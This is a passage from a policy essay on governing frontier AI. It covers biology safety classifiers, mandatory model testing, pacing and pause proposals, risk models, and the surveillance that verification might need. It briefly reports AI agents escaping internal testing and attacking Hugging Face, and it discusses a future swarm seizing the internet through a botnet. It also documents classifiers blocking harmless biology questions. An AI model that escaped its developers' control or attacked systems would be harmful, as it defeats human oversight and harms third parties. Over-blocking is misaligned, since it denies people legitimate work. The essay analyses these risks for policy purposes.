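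Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar programme in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company wants governments to require DNA screening, stockpile reusable respirators and make public buildings more resistant to airborne disease. It also wants the bodies that coordinate software repairs to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, each in under seven days. Many of these measures would be worth having however AI develops, and most would cost money without making patients wait longer for treatments. Anthropic warns that some would take years to build, so governments can't wait for an attack before they start.

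The approach works badly when the same research helps both attackers and defenders. A program that finds software flaws can be used to fix them or exploit them, and biologists sometimes have to grow a dangerous virus to make a vaccine against it. Some dangers also have no obvious defence. Anthropic admits that plans for withstanding a loss of control over AI are much less developed than those for biology and computer security. In January 2025, Buterin conceded that building defences might not be enough if superintelligence came within a few years. He suggested legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the computing power available for AI.

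Encryption is the main defensive technology against surveillance, but it doesn't hide where a phone is overnight or what its owner has posted in public.

### Filters and verified users

A company can also sell a powerful model while blocking its most dangerous uses. Anthropic does this in Fable 5 with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a weaker model.

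Sorting the requests is hard because medicine and weapons research often involve the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can detect a question about venom but often can't determine why someone is asking.

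Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology at first. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026 by an unnamed author, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

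One blocked question was about why tall giraffes might survive better than short ones. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The sample is too small to give precise rates, and exam questions aren't laboratory work, but a filter that blocked more high-school biology than virology was far too crude. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting.

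In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. By September, Anthropic said, biology was among the categories where its filters made the fewest mistakes. But most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, clinical work and teaching. The August version still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The classifier was therefore still blocking much of the work that is supposed to justify faster AI.

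Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless questions. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that stops 99 per cent of those questions and 1 per cent of all others will block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. That may be worthwhile, since a blocked question might delay a scientist by an hour and an engineered pandemic could kill millions. But thousands of lost hours can delay a treatment, and nobody has measured by how much.

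The usual remedy is to let verified scientists past the filter. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for advanced abilities through a verification programme. These programmes should recover much of the benefit lost to the filters, at least for large institutions. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the original preview, warned that the company might turn applicants away. A scientist who works alone, or at a little-known university in a poor country, will probably find it harder to qualify than a researcher at Pfizer.

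Verification is weakest against insiders. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked on anthrax defences at a US Army laboratory, so he would probably have passed any check of his credentials. A company can reduce this danger by monitoring what approved users do, but then it has to keep records of confidential research. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted in *AI #173* (Mowshowitz, 2026), fears that people may one day have to prove their citizenship electronically before they can use software. Some cryptographic methods that Buterin favours could help by letting a biologist prove that she has a licence without revealing her identity.

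None of these controls works once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and train it to ignore its safeguards. Companies could keep the most dangerous models private, or leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo's developers did. But strict limits on publishing weights would create problems for legitimate users. A hospital may want to run a model on its own machines to keep patients' records private, and a laboratory that depends on a company's servers can lose access suddenly.

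Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected another motive for such limits. When Anthropic warned in 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, he accused it of trying to frighten politicians into restricting open models, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei has since argued, in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), that rules can leave room for open models while addressing their specific risks. He is right that most open models need no special limits. But any test of a dangerous open model has to come before its release, because nobody can take the weights back.

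### Strict rules for models, light rules for products

In his policy essay of June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. He wants compulsory testing modelled on American aviation rules, by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises. The tests would cover four risks:

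1. Cyberattacks.
2. Biological weapons.
3. Loss of control over AI systems.
4. Automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

Amodei wants nearly the opposite for AI's products, including drugs, materials and energy technology. He worries more that existing regulators will delay these products than that they will miss a serious danger, so he also wants faster drug approval. This makes sense if a model and its products carry different kinds of risk. A bad drug harms the people who take it and can be withdrawn by a regulator, while a model that helps someone start a pandemic endangers people who have never used it.

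Anthropic's framework, which it published with the essay, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator review it.

The framework offers several ways to stop officials from abusing the power to block models. For example, the agency might have to win a court case before blocking a model, except in an emergency. It might also have to base its decision on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, instead of its own opinion of the risk.

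This went much further than other proposals at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), nobody in Washington was seriously considering anything as strong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones had become law.

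The main drawback of testing is delay. The earlier break-even figure was 0.75 percentage points for a year's delay, so a three-month test would need to cut the risk of universal death by about 0.19 percentage points to justify the delay. Real models will save far fewer people than that figure assumes, so a much smaller reduction would be enough. The test might also prevent harms short of extinction, and companies could do part of it while preparing the release.

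#### Too strict

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in long queues while China adopts no such rules. He thinks AI is too powerful to centralise, and he accuses Amodei of *regulatory capture*, meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to shut out competitors who can't afford to comply.

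Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks in the Fortune article *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, which is a fair answer to the claim that regulation destroys competition. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. This is a weaker answer, because labelling a video doesn't delay the release of a frontier model.

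The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the plan very well, since it exempts most small companies. But the exemption would also leave out non-profits such as the Arc Institute, which helped build the virus-designing Evo models, even though a small biology model can be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Separate rules for biological models could cover such developers without affecting ordinary software companies. Foreign developers that publish their models' weights would still be hard to regulate.

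#### Too weak

Other critics think the plan regulates AI at the wrong stage. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI, writing in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, wants worldwide limits on developing powerful AI, not only on releasing it. He fears that if democracies race to stay ahead, as Amodei proposes, they will cut corners on safety, and the losing side will have a reason to attack before it is too late.

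Anthropic's proposals partly cover models that a company uses only internally. The framework's risk reports must include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, and evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models. Mowshowitz therefore overstates the problem when he objects that the proposals "entirely ignore" internal models. But the government's power to block applies mainly to deployment, so it would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards. No regulator had to approve the restart.

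Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Amodei's essay gave loss of control one throwaway line. But the essay's plan does more about it than Soares implies, since loss of control is one of the four risks for which models would have to pass a test. The essay also allows for tougher rules if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and Amodei has since called for pacing AI development.

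The plan also depends on evaluators who are skilled and independent enough to find the danger. The critique *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of its model Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a version to review for other risks. Compulsory evaluation, which Anthropic proposed, would fill such gaps at Anthropic and other companies.

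### Why surveillance needs other remedies

A biology filter recognises dangerous subjects, but that approach doesn't help against surveillance, which consists largely of translating, summarising and matching records. Ordinary customers ask AI to do these tasks every day. Verifying customers doesn't help either, because the abuser may be an authorised government customer, such as an intelligence agency that can prove its identity and show that its contract is lawful. If the company still refuses, the agency can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did, or run an open model on its own computers.

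Amodei's testing plan leaves surveillance out of its four risk areas, so a model could pass every test and still be ideal for reading a nation's messages. Licensing might even make the problem worse, because an official who decides whether a company can sell its next model could use that power to punish it for refusing to help with surveillance. Mowshowitz writes that the government took Fable 5 offline at 90 minutes' notice in June, and that officials then wanted safeguards nobody could get around, which security experts consider impossible. The requirement to go to court would therefore protect citizens as well as companies, provided officials couldn't avoid it by calling every dispute an emergency.

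Effective remedies have to restrict what the government does with AI, whichever model it uses. Legislators can forbid agencies to buy or analyse certain data. A contract can rule out particular uses and let the supplier end the service if the agency breaks the terms. Courts can order an agency to stop and to delete what it has collected, but people seldom sue over surveillance they don't know about. Requiring agencies to log everything they ask an AI system to do, and giving independent inspectors access to the logs, would be a practical improvement. Software can record every search automatically, whereas the Stasi's officers could read a letter without leaving a trace.

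Governments can combine these methods, since each protects against different harms and costs science something different.

| Method | Benefits for medicine and science | Weapons and hacking | Mass surveillance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised models only | Keeps tools like AlphaFold but loses general research agents | Removes general coaching, but some specialised models are dangerous too | Little effect, because governments already have general models | Large reduction if every country complies |
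| Protective technology first | Keeps nearly all of them and may add new vaccines | Strong protection if the defences arrive in time | Encryption protects messages but not locations or public posts | Few known defences |
| Filters and verified users | Slows biologists, especially outside large institutions | Hinders novices, but not insiders or people with open models | Little effect on authorised government customers | Little effect |
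| Strict rules for models, light rules for products | Delays some models but may speed up drugs | Tests large developers and misses small biology models | Outside the four risk areas | Tests for it but can't reliably stop dangerous internal use |
| Laws, contracts and courts that limit government use | Keeps nearly all of them | Little effect | Strongest protection, where governments obey the courts | Little effect |

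## What would slowing AI cost, and would it need surveillance of its own?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that everyone did.

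### Leaders who changed their minds

Amodei's signature marked a change of position. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Semafor summarized his advice at the time as saying that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

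By September, Amodei was writing that "we must slow the pace". Besides AI's growing role in its own development, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
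2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors. So he has changed his mind about slowing down, but he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

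Sam Altman has moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials in July, and that OpenAI helped word the employees' statement. He also said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

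Karpf distrusts the plan because Anthropic proposed it while winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would suit Anthropic. That doesn't explain why its rivals liked the plan, but praising it commits them to nothing until somebody sets a limit. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Some legislators are more open to the companies acting first. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

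### What a year of safety work might achieve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a slowdown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the paper, a regulator promises that the risk of losing control of AI will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The delay is limited because a rival could otherwise catch up.

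Gan takes the scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months. Developers use half of it to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. The danger per month is

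λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

- *h* is the danger of running a model as capable as the current one.
- *k* is the danger that comes with each step up in capability, and *v* is the speed at which developers take those steps.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever it grows by about 0.69, the danger halves.

Developers who move more slowly take the same steps over more months and spend longer with each dangerous model. Delay therefore helps mainly by giving *S* time to grow.

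Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the rate Gan assumes, that would take 17.2 months even if they had all the computing power. If safety research is *a* times as productive as that, it takes 17.2/*a* months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay, so *a* must be at least 0.57. If it is lower, no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

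Under Gan's main policy, developers put all their computing power into safety for a year, then follow the original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that used to need half of it needs only an eighth, and most of the rest can go to safety too. This policy fulfils both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

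That 13 per cent loss includes 30 months at the start when customers get nothing. It looks small only because much better services arrive afterwards, and the first two years account for about 7 per cent of the five-year total. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start. It also leaves a risk of 8 per cent. Customers then lose about 4 per cent of the value over five years, but still lose about half the value of the first two years.

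Gan doesn't convert lost services into lost lives. If a biologist loses her research agent for 30 months, the model counts only the value of that service, not the harm to patients waiting for her results. Gan's policy also delays every new capability by a year, so the earlier break-even figure gives a rough check on lives. At most as many people die from a year's delay as a 0.75-point fall in risk saves. A fall from 75 to 8 per cent is almost 90 times as large as that break-even fall. If the full-speed risk were only 5 per cent and everything else scaled down with it, the fall would be about 4.5 points, still about six times the break-even figure. This check counts only the delay, so it leaves out any lives lost because doctors and researchers had no AI during the shutdown.

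These comparisons depend on the assumption that safety research works. If it achieved nothing, another rule Gan tests, which reserves fixed shares of computing power for safety and for customers, would raise the risk by about 5 points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. The promising result also depends on one group's guess about a different policy, because Gan infers how productive safety research is from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the danger from 75 to 40 per cent.

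Some safety work need not delay new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers taking the extra computing power for this work only from customers. For a loss equal to about two months of services, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was smaller to begin with. The year-long policy reduces the chance much more, but this option is a sensible place to start because it delays no capabilities.

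### How a pause could backfire

In Gan's calculations, developers follow the rules, but real developers might not. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Among other things, he worries that the work would move to less careful developers, or from companies into military programmes.

Moving a frontier project abroad is difficult because it needs thousands of specialised chips. A company that pauses alone can resume if its rivals don't follow, as Irving proposes. Military programmes are a harder problem. A government can exempt its own laboratories and hide them, and the people running them may care more about beating an enemy than about safety. A treaty could cover military data centres, but each side would have to let the other's inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has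 ever done so, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

Bostrom also worries that computing power would accumulate during a pause, and that developers could use all of it at once afterward and advance much faster than before. Gan calculates that a one-year pause at the start of the scenario would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points, even if nobody learned anything during it, because developers would later spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause that began after about month 13 of the 18 would raise the risk instead. But Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. If they make more mistakes when they have less time for testing, as seems likely, even an early pause could easily raise the risk. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping a speed limit after the pause, or by restricting chip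 production during it.

A pause might also become permanent, which an expiry date would help prevent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the START nuclear treaty of 1991, which had a term of 15 years, as perhaps the closest precedent. America and Russia renewed a later treaty, New START, for five years. With a fixed term, people who want a pause to continue have to win the argument again. But a pause could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute between two governments. Russia suspended its part in New START during the war in Ukraine. If an AI treaty collapsed like that, the race could restart immediately, with both sides holding more chips than when the pause began.

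Bostrom worries most that the system for enforcing a pause could drift towards totalitarianism. How likely that is depends on how closely countries would have to watch one another, which depends on how much there is to gain from cheating.

### If democracies slow down and others don't

According to the race argument, democracies must be the first to build very powerful AI, because the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage and authoritarian governments won't stop trying. On this view, even a modest slowdown is dangerous.

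How dangerous it would be for the US to pause alone depends on the size of its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US could pause for around six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project thinks catching up would take about a year. Its figure is longer than the present gap of four to eight months because a follower learns a lot by copying the leader, and runs out of things to copy as it catches up.

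*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival to the model. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone spends a year on safety before continuing, and to 27 per cent if both do. The leader can therefore achieve most of the reduction by itself, provided it pauses early. But in this model a monthly risk ceiling makes the world more dangerous if the rival keeps racing. The ceiling lowers the leader's own risk but slows it late in the scenario, when the rival can catch up having done much less safety research. The 8 per cent from Gan's other paper was calculated without a rival, so it isn't an estimate of the risk to the world.

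These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' AI, for example by using its own to stop the other's. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 per cent even if both countries pause for two years. The race argument similarly assumes that democracies, if they won, could control what the losers built afterwards. If they couldn't, winning would protect them much less.

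The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question that assumption in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) They argue that racing isn't even in a country's own interest, because it leaves safety researchers less time, makes nuclear conflict more likely, and may not let the winner dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk.

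This is a strong argument against going as fast as possible, but a weaker one against staying ahead. If talks fail, a democracy has good reason not to let an autocracy overtake it. But if its lead is big enough, it can slow down and still stay ahead. A six-month lead doesn't make a country any safer unless it uses some of that time for safety.

Cooperation would last only while cheating didn't pay. Gan illustrates this with invented values. An agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and secretly breaking the agreement without being caught is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts, and both are back in a race worth 1.0. With a probability *p* of being caught, a country does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

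2.5 ≥ *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

which means *p* must be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors don't need to be very good, then, as long as both governments calculate like this. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three.

But inspectors have to catch a cheating country before it overtakes its rival, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start would need less than six after two years. Faster detection requires more inspection. On Gan's figures, after about 19 months the inspection would cost more than the agreement was worth. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Limiting the growth of computing power would give inspectors more time.

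The inspection cost in these figures covers only resources, not the military secrets a country would reveal to its rival or the privacy its citizens might lose.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom made the best-known argument for extreme surveillance in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody could be sure of that before physicists had done the work. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current.

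His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. He means that states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes or stop one another from doing global harm, and that people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way, there are about 800 such people worldwide. The police can't know who those people are, so stopping them would require watching everyone.

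Bostrom describes how they might do so. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI would screen the recordings for forbidden activity. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the system, and he warns that a despot could use it. AI that could do this screening was still hypothetical in 2019, but today a government could afford to have AI read everything its citizens write.

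Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports watching everyone only when almost anyone could cause the disaster. Building frontier AI still takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government could watch just the few organisations that have them. If people could download a future model that could guide anyone through making a pandemic virus, governments would have a strong reason to watch everybody. Enforcing a slowdown would take some surveillance, but watching a few hundred data centres now might let governments avoid watching 8 billion people later. This works only if dangerous AI continues to need large data centres.

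### Watching chips or watching people

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies first on controlling chips and their use. Countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They would track new chips from the factory, and anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would not need to check ordinary laptops or games consoles. People could keep using existing models, but biologists would be restricted in training large new ones. The Arc Institute used roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Evo 2, so it would need an exemption to train another model that large.

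Some checks on chips reveal very little. For example, a trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and on-site inspection as invasive. But inspection mostly exposes companies and armies. Inspectors could count chips, or measure whether the chips are training a model or running one, without reading anyone's data.

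Checks on chips aren't enough for a long halt, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than 8 H100s provide to develop around half of the new methods in two leading models. The treaty would let anyone own twice that much unmonitored, so it would also ban some research. Checking compliance with that ban is much more intrusive than checking chips. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews, lie detectors, undercover operations and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Inspectors might have to watch only the tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI, but including every software engineer would raise the number to tens of millions.

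Another of Scher's methods, scanning what people type into AI systems and the replies they get, poses the greatest threat to ordinary people's privacy. AI agents increasingly do AI research themselves, so inspectors would want to check that nobody was using a permitted model for forbidden work. But people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Companies already scan for some dangerous requests, and the software could pass only suspicious cases to a human inspector. Even so, if people held a billion conversations a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to read a million private conversations a day. A government could also use the same software to look for plans for a strike instead of AI research.

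| What inspectors check | What it would reveal about ordinary people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Nothing | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Data centres and what their chips are doing | Little, if inspectors can't read customers' data | Misses hidden sites |
| Known AI researchers | Messages from colleagues, and possibly from friends and family | Misses unknown researchers and AI agents |
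| Prompts and answers | Anything people tell a chatbot | Misses models on unmonitored chips |
| Intelligence on unknown projects | Potentially anyone's messages and payments | Small projects leave few traces |

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression. Scher and colleagues also concede that their treaty could help authoritarians, but they think the present course would help them more. They may be right about AI that could replace soldiers and police officers, because a halt would delay it, but the treaty would leave today's surveillance tools in use. If it also required governments to scan everyone's prompts, it could make mass surveillance worse.

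A ban could work without catching everyone who broke it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, because most people and investors obey the law. The guess is rough and assumes that people expect offenders to be punished. But it suggests that governments could start with whistleblowers and chip inspections, and leave private conversations alone unless they found evidence of serious cheating.

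How much surveillance a slowdown needs depends largely on how long it lasts. A company can pause by itself without anyone watching the public, and evaluators inside the company can confirm that it has stopped. America and China could probably verify a pause of a year or two mainly by monitoring chips and data centres, since a secret project would have little time to find methods that need much less computing power. A ban lasting decades would give it that time. Governments would then have to accept that some forbidden research would go undetected, or start watching researchers and perhaps everyone who uses AI.
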